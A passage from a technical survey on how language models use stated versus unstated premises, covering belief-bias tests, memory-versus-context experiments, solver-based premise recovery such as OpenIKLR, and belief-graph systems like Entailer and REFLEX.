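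One of Gemini's answers that was marked wrong shows how hard it is to identify belief bias from a verdict. The premises were that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion was that some vehicles are bikes. The official label was "invalid", and Muhamad and colleagues attributed Gemini's answer of "valid" to the conclusion being true. But if every bike is a vehicle, and there are bikes, then some vehicles are bikes. Kartáč and colleagues found a similar item about birds and noted that it is logically valid, though it lacks the form of a proper syllogism. They also report that the organisers had told entrants to assume that the categories are not empty. Gemini may have reasoned correctly from the premise that bikes exist, or it may just have recognised a true sentence, and it would have answered "valid" in either case.

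Models still have more trouble with longer or less tidy problems than with syllogisms. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested six recent models on working out the consequences of a counterfactual premise at length, and reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect. Models also don't always object when the stated premises contradict each other. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was given 800 questions with an explicit contradiction in the premises. It stopped at the contradiction in 56% of them and went on deducing in the rest.

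Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found content effects when models reasoned about obligation and permission. Even the best models were often inconsistent in basic steps, such as inferring that an obligatory act is permitted. This matters for audits because many of the sets of rules people would want a model to follow, such as laws and company policies, consist of obligations and permissions.

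### Testing whether an answer came from the input or from memory

The simplest test is to ask the question without the input. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LOGicalThought* with questions about contracts and US tax law, many of which they had rewritten to include negations, conditions and exceptions.

| Model | Tax law, without the statute | Tax law, with it | Contracts, without the contract | Contracts, with it |
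|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.1% | 62.8% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 59.4% | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| o3-mini | 58.2% | 61.3% | 42.7% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 65.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% |

The first two models did about as well on tax law without the statute as with it (the standard errors are around three points). A user who supplied the statute and got a correct answer from one of them would have little reason to think the statute had contributed. The contracts helped every model in the table. But picking at random among the three labels would get about a third of the contract questions right, and DeepSeek R1 got more than half right without a contract, presumably because it could guess what contracts usually contain.

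This test shows only what a model *could* do from memory. A model that can recall the tax code might still work from the statute when the prompt includes it. A low score without the input is more informative, because it shows that memory alone is not enough to produce most of the answers.

When a document and a model's memory support the same answer, researchers can change the document to find out which one the model used. They might change it to read "The capital of France is Tokyo". If the model answers "Tokyo", it must have used the document, and if it answers "Paris", it relied on memory. But the result depends on the wording of the false statement. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 31 models chose between a country's real capital and a false one given in the prompt. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models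 more likely to give the false capital. The median increase in its probability was 0.19, and the largest was 0.57. A model that ignores a false claim in one line may therefore accept it in a well-written paragraph, so a test with only one wording can't show how the model treats its input in general.

A more basic limitation is that altering the document shows where "Tokyo" came from, when the auditor wanted to know where "Paris" came from. A model might rely on memory when its memory and the document agree, and use the document only when they conflict.

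Researchers can avoid an open conflict between a text and a model's memory by replacing familiar names with invented ones, so that the model can't answer from memory. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing people, places, dates and numbers, following rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five killed, the new numbers must also add up.

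All nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the fictitious articles when the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for Olmo 3 7B Instruct on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. When the models got a fictitious question wrong, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real topic, such as the Apollo programme, so Tighidet and colleagues conclude that memory helps in some less direct way than letting models recite facts instead of reading.

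Part of the drop may have little to do with reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions and on questions whose answers it only had to copy from the text, so unfamiliar names may just be harder to keep track of. Memory can therefore improve an answer without supplying it, and an auditor who searched the answer for facts missing from the document would not detect this.

The most direct tests intervene inside the network. While a model processes text, it stores vectors for each word, called the *key-value cache*, which it uses when processing later words. Afendulev and colleagues had four models answer simple factual questions with a document in the input, altered parts of the cache, and then asked each model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

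Replacing or deleting the stored document never changed where the models reported their answers came from. For example, a model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still attributed its answer to the document after the cached document was replaced with one about something else. Afendulev and colleagues then took two runs in which a model had given the same answer after reading different documents, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report always switched to match the run the cache came from. The models were therefore relying on traces left over from answering, rather than comparing the answer with the document again.

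That is encouraging, because such a trace could in principle record what the model used. But it could also record only that a relevant document was present. Afendulev and colleagues can't tell which, and they don't claim that the reports are accurate. The experiment also included only runs in which the model initially gave both the expected answer and the expected report. If a document states that the capital is Paris and the model attributes "Paris" to the document, we still don't know whether that attribution is correct.

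### Should a model use only what it is told?

One response to these difficulties is to exclude unstated knowledge. The language model translates the input into logic, and a formal solver decides what follows. The solver's proof lists every premise it used, so the premises that justify the answer are also the ones that produced it. If a necessary premise is missing, the solver finds no proof, and the user learns that the input was incomplete.

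The case for having a model translate arguments into formulas and a solver judge them is strongest in law and medicine, where Nananukul and colleagues argue that people need conclusions they can verify. The method also works well on tests. In experiments by Kartáč and colleagues, a small model with 4 billion parameters judged 84.2% of syllogisms correctly on its own, with a content effect (the influence of an argument's plausibility on judgments of its validity) of 14.7 points. When the model only translated the arguments and a solver judged them, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points. The gain depended on the solver, since the model did even worse when it judged the finished formulas itself than when it judged the original sentences.

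Training can also remove belief bias without a solver. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned an ordinary network on artificial syllogisms, and it scored 100% with no content effect on the multilingual validity test. But such a network gives only a verdict, so it wouldn't help an auditor find out what the verdict was based on.

The main objection is that real rulebases are never complete. Bar-Hillel made this point about McCarthy's trip to the airport, and MYCIN's advice on cholera shows the harm a missing rule can cause. Laws have exceptions, and a single new fact can make a general rule inapplicable. Anyone applying the rule has to assume that none of the exceptions holds, and the input may not mention most of them. A system restricted to stated premises must either make that assumption by convention or decline to answer, as it would in the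 whale example. The next section covers how often solvers fail for lack of a premise.

Translating an argument for a solver can also require unstated knowledge. Muhamad and colleagues describe the argument that some canines are not poodles, because all dogs are canines and some dogs are not poodles. In French, the word "chien" stood for both "dog" and "canine", so the premise that all dogs are canines became "All dogs are dogs" and the program rejected a valid argument. Translating it correctly requires knowing that dogs and canines are different categories, which the French text doesn't state. The small model used by Kartáč and colleagues turned "not composed of computers" into a new category, "noncomputer", which the solver couldn't connect to computers.

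Nananukul and colleagues' own system puts several steps between the text and the verdict. A language model selects the relevant rules and translates them into a logic program. The system discards any parts that don't run, and a language model then reads what is left and gives the final answer. A rule can therefore be lost before the last step, where the model's beliefs can also affect the answer. With this system, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on tax law rose from 59.4% to 74.0%, but ordinary written reasoning raised it to almost exactly the same level.

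People who prepare the rules and check the answers can make the same mistakes as the models. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 apparent errors by their system on practice data and found that the official label was wrong in ten of them. One mislabeled argument was that all animals are flightless and every bird is an animal, so no birds can fly. The argument is valid but was labeled invalid, which is the kind of error belief bias would produce.

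The two positions are easier to reconcile if the system may use unstated knowledge but has to write it down first. The language model could propose "A whale is a mammal", and the solver could then derive the answer from only that sentence and the mammal rule. An auditor could look up whether the sentence is true, and would know that the system had used it because the solver had nothing else to work with. The model might still choose premises that support an answer it was already likely to give. The auditor would then have to find out which true and relevant facts it had left out, because the proof wouldn't show them.

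## Can missing premises be found by reasoning back from the conclusion?

One way a system can find its unstated premises is abduction, which means starting from the conclusion and looking for statements that would complete the argument.

### What counts as a missing premise

Write Γ for the stated premises and φ for the conclusion, and suppose that Γ does not entail φ. Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, define the task as finding a smallest set of statements Δ such that

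Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ, and every statement in Δ is true.

In the whale example, Γ contains the rule about mammals, φ is "A whale has a belly button", and Δ can be the single statement "A whale is a mammal".

These conditions still allow worthless answers. Let γ be all the stated premises joined by "and". The statement γ → φ always completes the argument, and classical logic counts it as true whenever φ is true. "If mammals have belly buttons, then whales do" is therefore true, sufficient and only one statement long. It is also the weakest premise that works. If some other Δ completes the argument, then

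Δ ⊨ γ → φ,

so every other solution assumes at least as much. A search for the most cautious premise would return this conditional every time. Another worthless answer is φ itself.

Δ therefore also has to be informative, which is harder to define. One reasonable requirement is that people can check Δ without first finding out whether φ is true. They can look up whether whales are mammals without knowing anything about navels, but to check the conditional they would have to find out whether whales have navels. Another is that Δ should support further conclusions. "Whales are mammals" and "Mammals produce milk" together imply that whales produce milk, whereas combining the conditional with "Mammals produce milk" implies nothing new.

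The umbrella argument shows why the generality of a missing premise matters. The premise "If today's report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella today" only restates the argument, whereas "Whenever the report predicts rain, people should take an umbrella" also covers other days, and someone could dispute it. Feng and Hunter write the missing premise as r → u, where r is the forecast and u is taking the umbrella, so their notation can't distinguish the two versions.

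When the stated premises are false, as they often are in puzzles, the definition must also require Γ ∪ Δ to be consistent. If the input states that whales are fish and Δ adds the true statement that they are not, the two contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including φ.

### One missing fact in an invented world

Tafjord and colleagues tried a restricted version of abduction in 2020. They trained T5 to read a rulebase and an unprovable hypothesis, then list every fact that would make the hypothesis provable if added on its own, apart from the hypothesis itself. The rulebases were small enough that a program could generate the correct answers for training by checking every possible fact with a theorem prover.

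In one example the hypothesis is "Dave is rough", and the rules include "If someone is young then they are smart" and "All smart people are rough". The expected answers are "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". A fact about Dave's colour would also work under the rules as printed, but the published answer omits it.

The network produced exactly the right list for 94.5% of new problems. It found 98.5% of the missing facts that completed one-step proofs, but only 75.8% of those that completed four-step proofs. Without further training, it got 83.5% of the lists right on the hand-written rulebases about birds and circuits.

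Tafjord and colleagues proposed applying this to the answers in *Leap-Of-Thought*. The network would first find the missing fact, then write a full proof, which would reveal the implicit knowledge behind the answer. But the network was trained on invented worlds, where "Dave is young" is neither true nor false, so nothing in its training taught it to prefer true facts. Its input is also only the rulebase and the conclusion, so the fact it finds may not be one used by the network that gave the answer.

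### How OpenIKLR fills a gap

The system built by Mo and colleagues, OpenIKLR, can add several premises, including rules, and checks whether they are true. It combines a general language model with a theorem prover called Prover9. Their example starts from the sentence "The nail is made of iron" and the question of whether a nail can conduct electricity:

1. The language model translates the sentence into MadeOf(nail, iron) and the question into Conduct(nail).
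2. The solver fails to derive the second formula from the first.
3. The language model reads the failed proof and proposes Conduct(iron), meaning that iron can conduct electricity. The solver fails again, because nothing connects an object's properties with those of its material.
4. The model adds a rule: for every x and y, MadeOf(x, y) ∧ Conduct(y) → Conduct(x). The solver now finds a proof.
5. The model judges the two added statements in ordinary English. It accepts both, and the system answers "true".

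The rule in step 4 is informative because it applies to both copper wires and steel spoons. However, OpenIKLR doesn't require premises to be informative in this way. It instructs the model to propose one to four relevant, commonsense premises, using as few as possible.

When the fact check rejects a premise, the model must replace it with a true one that still completes the proof. OpenIKLR allows four rounds. If the solver found a proof in at least three of them but the fact check rejected the premises every time, the system normally answers "false". In the remaining cases, it uses the model's ordinary chain-of-thought answer instead.

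### How well it works

Mo and colleagues tested the system on two collections of logic problems, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the premises that were common knowledge, then deleted up to four of them per problem. In the hardest versions, 90% of the problems were missing at least one premise.

The results give an idea of how often solvers fail for lack of a premise. LINC, an earlier system, translates problems into logic and calls a solver, but never adds premises. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, it scored 40.0% on FOLIO when half of the problems were incomplete and 23.8% when 90% were. If a is its accuracy on complete problems and b its accuracy on incomplete ones, then

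0.5a + 0.5b = 0.400,

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.238,

which gives about 60% for a and 20% for b. Missing premises were therefore a serious problem, but LINC also failed on about four complete problems in ten.

On the hardest version of Multi-LogiEval, OpenIKLR scored 68.5% with the same language model, against 50.6% for chain of thought and 20.7% for LINC. This looks like a large improvement, but the test is very unbalanced. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores fit only if 575 of the 699 correct answers are "true". They also let us separate the two kinds of problem:

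| Method | Answer is "true" (575) | Answer is "false" (124) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 24.2% | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Chain of thought | 42.8% | 87.1% | 50.6% |
| OpenIKLR | 69.4% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Always answering "true" | 100% | 0% | 82.3% |

OpenIKLR correctly judged 153 more true statements than chain of thought, but 28 fewer false ones. Averaging the first two columns, which weights true and false statements equally, gives about 67% for OpenIKLR and 65% for chain of thought. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from answering "true" more often, as expected of a system that searches for ways to prove the conclusion. Chain of thought may also have scored badly because the model judged only what followed from the stated premises, in which case it was right not to answer "true" under the strict open-world convention.

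FOLIO is a fairer test, since only about 55% of its answers are "true". OpenIKLR scored 90.8% on it, compared with 83.4% for chain of thought and 85.1% for direct answers. On two collections of legal questions, one Chinese and one American, OpenIKLR scored 2 to 6 points higher than chain of thought with each of three models.

Mo and colleagues also tested the system on Multi-LogiEval with parts removed. With translation and a solver but no new premises, accuracy was 51.8%, barely better than chain of thought. With new premises but no solver to check that they completed the proof, it was 59.0%. With new premises and the solver but no fact check, it was 64.3%.

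Searching a database for the missing premise worked less well than having the model propose one. In one problem, someone boils water at 5,000 metres, and the missing premise is that lower pressure lowers the boiling point. The search returned sentences about boiling water at altitude to make it safe and about mountaineers' stoves, which are on topic but don't help the proof. GPT-4.1 judged that 69% of the retrieved sentences were neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion, and human experts reached a similar figure on a sample of 100 cases. Adding such sentences to the input made OpenIKLR less accurate.

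### Does a shorter list mean better premises?

Without the instruction to use as few premises as possible, DeepSeek-V3.2 added 6.2 premises on average instead of 1.8, and accuracy on Multi-LogiEval fell from 68.5% to 64.5%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The instruction doesn't guarantee the smallest set, though. The solver could check for unneeded premises by removing each added one in turn and retrying the proof, but OpenIKLR doesn't do this.

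Short lists weren't always more truthful. On FOLIO, the share of Qwen3-235B's added premises that were rated factual fell from 97.7% to 81.0% when the model had to be brief. Its lists also shrank from 11.2 premises to 1.8, so the average number of false premises per list was

11.2 × 0.023 ≈ 0.26 without the instruction, and 1.8 × 0.190 ≈ 0.34 with it.

The longer lists probably looked more accurate because the model had added filler that was true. A short list is easier to audit, but someone still has to check every item.

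Mo and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for short lists as well. They derive an upper limit on the system's expected error on new problems, and show that the limit rises with the average number of added premises. But the derivation starts by giving each possible set of premises a prior weight proportional to

exp(−α|Δ|), where α > 0 and |Δ| is the number of premises.

The preference for small sets is therefore an assumption of the argument, so the theorem isn't independent evidence that small sets are more likely to be right.

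### Where OpenIKLR can go wrong

Translating English into logic is the most common source of failure. Mo and colleagues traced each problem the system got wrong to its earliest faulty step, and for 78.5% of them that step was translation. Because they counted only the earliest error, some of these problems may also have had bad premises. A translation error can create a gap that isn't in the original argument, and the model will then look for a premise to fill it.

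The fact check matters because premises that complete a proof are often false. In the first round, the check rejected the premises in 80% of the cases where the solver had found a proof, and in the fourth round it rejected them in 44%. But a language model does the checking, and if the same model proposed the premises, it can confirm its own errors, such as the premise that whales are fish.

The standard for truth is also loose. The instructions tell the model to accept widely held beliefs and typical tendencies, "even if the statement allows for exceptions", so a popular misconception could pass. But the solver treats every rule as having no exceptions. The model could reasonably accept "Mammals give birth to live young" as a general truth, and the solver would then prove that a platypus does. One of the sample answers in the instructions is "All episodes of The Bachelor air on Monday at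 8 pm", which at best describes the programme's usual slot. The model also judges each premise separately, so it may miss a contradiction between a true premise and the input.

OpenIKLR searches only for premises that would prove the conclusion, not ones that would disprove it, so its "false" answers have weaker support than its "true" answers. When it answers "false" because the fact check kept rejecting premises, it treats the lack of a proof as disproof, which is a kind of closed-world assumption. Running the same search on the opposite conclusion would show whether equally plausible premises support that conclusion.

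When an answer comes from a completed proof, auditors can check its list of premises, but when it comes from the chain-of-thought fallback, they have only the model's written reasoning. The overall accuracy combines both kinds of answer. The F1 score for proved answers alone was usually above 90%, so a user might do better to rely only on those and treat the fallback answers as unproved.

### Completing everyday arguments

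Arguments in ordinary conversation are harder to put into logic than textbook problems. Feng and Hunter's first system for enthymemes (arguments with unstated premises) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to write one to three statements connecting a premise to a claim. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of concepts and relations, which another program converts into logic. The system treats concepts as the same if they are similar enough. For example, "tiger walking" and "tiger moving" have a similarity of 0.85, so a premise about one can support a claim about the other. Finally, a solver checks whether the claim follows.

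Feng and Hunter tested this on short stories and on debating arguments, using 250 examples of each in which the claim was supposed to follow. The table gives the share for which the system found that it did:

| Premises added | Stories | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The correct premise from the dataset | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step written by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Three steps written by the model | 71.6% | 56.0% |

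The correct premise made almost no difference, so when this system fails to find a proof, we can't conclude that a premise is missing. The system also classified half of the story endings as following from the opening alone, which is far too many, since the stories were chosen because something is missing in the middle.

The translation into logic may explain this. The formulas contain "and" and "not" but no "if-then", so most premises are represented as collections of linked concepts, not as rules. A claim is then easiest to prove when its concepts closely resemble those already in the premises. Steps that gradually approach the claim's wording will therefore help, whether or not they contain the principle behind the argument.

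*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) presents a later system in which the language model is told whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim and then writes the steps in between. In one example, the claim is that landfills are bad for handling trash, and the premise is that they produce a lot of odor. The model wrote that odor indicates poor decomposition, decomposition releases harmful gases, the gases pollute the air, air pollution harms health, and health hazards show inadequate waste management.

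The rest of the system then classifies each pair of statements as supporting, contradicting or unrelated. On 420 pairs, accuracy rose from 42.6% with no added steps to 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the language model already had the right answer when it added steps, and it added none to the unrelated pairs. The improvement therefore shows that the system recognises a relation better once a model has spelled it out, but it doesn't show that the system can discover one.

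Feng and Hunter originally had the model write six steps, but discarded the last because it very often repeated the claim, which is the worthless solution Δ = {φ} again. Discarding one step may not exclude this solution, since an earlier step can also paraphrase the claim. Neither system checks whether the added statements are true, so either could accept a doubtful one such as "Odor indicates poor waste decomposition".

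### Tests where the missing premise is known

Researchers can test premise recovery more strictly by starting with a complete argument and deleting part of it. Yang, Chen and Sattler did this in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), using a medical ontology called SNOMED CT. An *ontology* is a catalogue of categories with formal statements, called *axioms*, about how the categories are related, and SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms. For each conclusion, they found a smallest set of axioms that entailed it, removed between one and four, and gave the rest to OpenAI's o4-mini.

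The model was good at noticing that something was missing. Its F1 score for telling complete sets from incomplete ones was about 0.93, however many axioms were gone. It was worse at picking out the remaining axioms that belonged to the argument. The researchers scored this by overlap: if S is the set that the model chose and S* the correct set,

overlap = |S ∩ S*| / |S ∪ S*|.

The overlap fell by up to 38% as more axioms were removed. A model can therefore recognise that an argument is incomplete without clearly identifying its structure. The test did not require the model to name the missing axioms, which would have been a natural next step because the correct answers were known.

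*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) studied premises that people left out of real documents. Software teams often write a short record of each major design decision. For example, the team behind Content Publisher, a program used by the British government's website, decided to save every edition of a document in the program's own database. This depended on an earlier decision to have such a database, but the record of the later decision never mentions the earlier one.

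Sandulu and colleagues count an earlier decision as a premise of a later one if reversing the earlier decision would force the team to review the later one. This definition avoids the problem of trivial conditionals, because only decisions that the team actually made can be premises. It also makes the task easier than inventing a premise, since the model chooses from a list of up to 40 earlier decisions.

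The main test covered 60 decisions and 61 premises. Qwen3.8-27B had an F1 score of 0.756, compared with 0.466 for a method that counted shared words. GLM-5.3, a much larger model, scored 0.799, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

Only 16 of the premises were clearly implicit, meaning that the later record didn't refer to them. Word counting found two of these. Qwen3.8-27B found 67% without written reasoning and 94% with it, averaged over three runs. With so few cases, each premise accounts for about six percentage points, and the gain from reasoning was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.066). The model also listed more decisions when it reasoned, which raises the chance of including the right ones. When word counting could make the same number of guesses, its gain was 69% as large as the model's.

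The labels add further uncertainty. Two Claude models labelled which decisions were premises. A person checked whether 32 of the premises were stated or implicit, and agreed with the models on 30. But when the researchers removed one worked example from the labelling instructions and repeated the process, only 12 of the original 16 implicit premises reappeared. The study is good evidence that models find more unstated dependencies than word matching does, but it can't give a precise success rate.

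### When only the user knows the premise

Some gaps can't be filled from general knowledge. Suppose a user asks how long a train takes to travel 120 kilometres but doesn't give its speed. Any speed would complete the calculation, and the model can't work out the right one from what it learned in pretraining.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle such questions. They took complete problems, mapped the steps of each solution, and removed or blurred a condition that the solution needed. This produced 120,000 training examples. A classifier sorted the model's responses into five kinds, each with its own reward. For the train, they might look like this:

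| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the premise | "How fast is the train?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "120/v hours, where v is its speed in km/h" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 60 km/h, two hours" | −0.3 |
| Makes up a value silently | "Two hours" | −1.0 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 on 274 new problems that people had checked. Rewarding it only for correct answers to complete problems lowered the score to 8.7, so ordinary training in problem solving made the model more likely to invent missing information. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions raised the score to 48.7, and the new method raised it to 51.7. Most of the improvement came from learning not to guess. During training, abstaining became common early, while asking questions and giving conditional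 answers increased more slowly.

The comparison with refusal training slightly favours the new method because the test scores the same behavior that the training rewarded. The new method was also slightly less accurate on ordinary problems, scoring 91.5% on school mathematics against 93.9% for the model trained only on complete problems. In a smaller experiment, where half of the training problems had a premise missing instead of 30%, accuracy was much lower, at 82.1%.

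The rewards suit missing quantities better than missing common knowledge. "Assuming that whales are mammals, yes" would serve an auditor well, since it states the hidden premise. Yet it has the same form as "Assuming 60 km/h, two hours", which the rewards penalize. A model needs to distinguish gaps that only the user can fill from gaps it can fill from its own knowledge, where it should state the premise. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial gaps may not reflect the messier omissions in real questions. They also trained models only to ask for the missing premise, not to continue the conversation after receiving it.

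### From a sufficient premise to one that the model used

The premises in a completed OpenIKLR proof produced its answer, but they may have played no part in an answer that a language model gave by itself. If a model immediately answers that an iron nail conducts electricity, the answer may come directly from a memorized fact that nails conduct.

Asking the model about a plastic nail could help show whether it relied on the material. But even consistent answers show only that the model has the relevant knowledge, not that it used that knowledge to answer the original question.

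Stronger evidence would come from applying Sandulu and colleagues' test to the model, by reversing the premise and checking whether the answer changes. An investigator would have to change what the network stores or computes about iron without changing its other knowledge, which the edits by Hase and colleagues often failed to do. Writing "Iron does not conduct electricity" in the input isn't enough, because the model might follow that sentence even if it had relied on something else before. Abduction makes the search more manageable by supplying specific premises to test, but it can miss the one the model actually used, especially if that premise is false.

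## Can a model report which unstated facts it relied on?

Abduction can miss the premises a model used, so an obvious alternative is to ask the model. Researchers have questioned models about many related statements and assembled the replies into an argument. They have also read the models' chains of thought. The main concern with both methods is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the answer.

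### Proving an answer from the model's own beliefs

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a system that supports each answer with statements the model itself "believes". As in the belief test of 2020, this means that the model answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. The system is now mostly of historical interest because it runs on T5-11B, an old model fine-tuned for the task.

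Entailer works as follows:

1. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity".
2. The network proposes premises that would entail the hypothesis, such as "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
3. The network scores each premise from 0 to 1 for truth, and separately scores whether the premises entail the hypothesis.
4. Entailer treats each premise as a new hypothesis and repeats the process, up to three levels deep.

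If e is the score for the entailment and s(p) is the score for a premise p, then

proof score = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × e.

Here s(p) is the higher of the network's direct score for p and the score of the best proof of p. Entailer keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the direct score. In the armor example, the network gave the hypothesis an uncertain score but gave both premises high scores. If it scored the hypothesis 0.60, the premises 0.98 and 0.97, and the entailment 0.99, the proof would score 0.94 and Entailer would keep it. Finally, Entailer chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

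The scoring in step 3 is essential because the network will generate an attempted proof of almost any statement. For example, its proof that rabbits have six legs used the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Entailer scored 75.2% and 75.4%, while the network alone scored 75.2% and 74.1%, so producing proofs did not lower accuracy. Six people also compared 100 of Entailer's proofs, all for correct answers, with explanations from another system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises to be correct.

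Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the network got right when it answered directly. A third of the errors came from a false belief and nearly half from bad reasoning. In a fifth of the cases, one premise nearly repeated the conclusion, which is also a common problem in abduction.

The proofs are faithful to Entailer's answers because Entailer uses them to choose those answers. They don't explain how the network answers by itself or how it scores each premise. When Tafjord and colleagues let the system choose the answer with the highest confidence, whether from a proof or from the network alone, for about one question in six or seven it chose an answer other than the one with the best proof.

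### Resolving contradictions

Entailer assumes that the network's beliefs are consistent, but they often aren't. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about heating ice. The network accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion.

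Their system, REFLEX, ran on the same older network as Entailer and is also mainly of historical interest. It starts from the answer options and repeatedly prompts the network for premises for each statement and its negation. The result is a *belief graph*, a set of statements connected by rules. Each statement is labeled "true" or "false" and has a confidence, and each rule has a weight. Further rules require that a statement and its negation have opposite labels, and that exactly one answer option is true. A typical graph has over 350 nodes.

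A constraint solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest cost:

cost = total confidence of the labels changed + total weight of the rules broken.

In the ice example, leaving the puddle statement labeled "false" breaks the rule that connects it to melting. It also conflicts with the network's "false" label for "Heating ice will not leave a puddle". Changing the puddle statement's label to "true" resolves both conflicts, so the solver makes that change and REFLEX answers correctly.

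Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusion the system also accepted:

| | EntailmentBank | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, network alone | 87.0% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Consistency, REFLEX | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, network alone | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy, REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver is designed to remove conflicts. The gain made little difference to accuracy because consistent beliefs can still be false. For example, the network treated river deltas as reservoirs and reservoirs as always able to provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct belief about deltas to an incorrect one.

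Belief graphs can also miss premises. In about 30% of a sample of 50 wrong answers, the graph lacked an important rule. When asked which organ a person can't survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because its graph left out the fact that people can live with one lung. Like Entailer's proofs, the graph explains the whole system's answer, and Kassner and colleagues make no claims about how the network reasons internally.

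### Newer ways of asking about beliefs

Later work has extended these ideas. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) extracts a model's beliefs about a whole topic instead of a single question. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates a model's answers into logic one at a time and uses a solver to check whether each is consistent with the earlier ones. If one isn't, the solver identifies a group of answers that can't all be true, so an auditor knows which answers to examine.

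*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) searches for the belief b that best connects a question x to the model's answer y, by maximizing

P(b | x) × P(y | x, b).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes b after the question, and the second is the probability that it then gives the answer. By Bayes' rule, the b that maximizes their product is also the most probable b given the question and the answer. This is a sensible way to choose among candidate premises, but it finds what the model would probably write between the question and the answer, which may not be a belief the model used when it answered without writing a premise first.

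The closest successor to Entailer is VeriCoT, which looks for the premises behind each step of a written argument. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023, and the model writes "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". VeriCoT translates this step into logic, and a solver finds that it doesn't follow from what came before. A language model then supplies the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth:

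age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

With this premise, the solver can derive the step. If the model had written "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported an error.

The system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verified 45.2% of the arguments for ProofWriter problems, 25.3% for biomedical questions and 15.2% for tax law. A version that couldn't add premises verified at most 3.3% on any of the three. The added premises include facts from the question and supporting documents as well as common knowledge, so these figures don't show how much common knowledge the arguments left out.

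Verified arguments usually led to correct answers. On ProofWriter, 94.1% did, compared with 75.8% of all arguments, but on biomedical questions the gain was only about three percentage points. A language model judged 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, but only 77% to 81% necessary. Many of the premises not judged necessary may still be true, and VeriCoT doesn't test whether the model that wrote the argument had used any of them.

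Asking about beliefs also assumes that the answers don't depend much on how the questioner asks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that models assign to statements are coherent. For instance, "It is an animal" should be at least as probable as "It is a mammal". Models' judgements often violated such rules across separate conversations, but those of stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This is a problem for an auditor, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply be making its later ones consistent with them. More encouragingly, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' beliefs are rarely perfectly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so.

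### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought is easier to obtain than a belief graph because many models write one anyway. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

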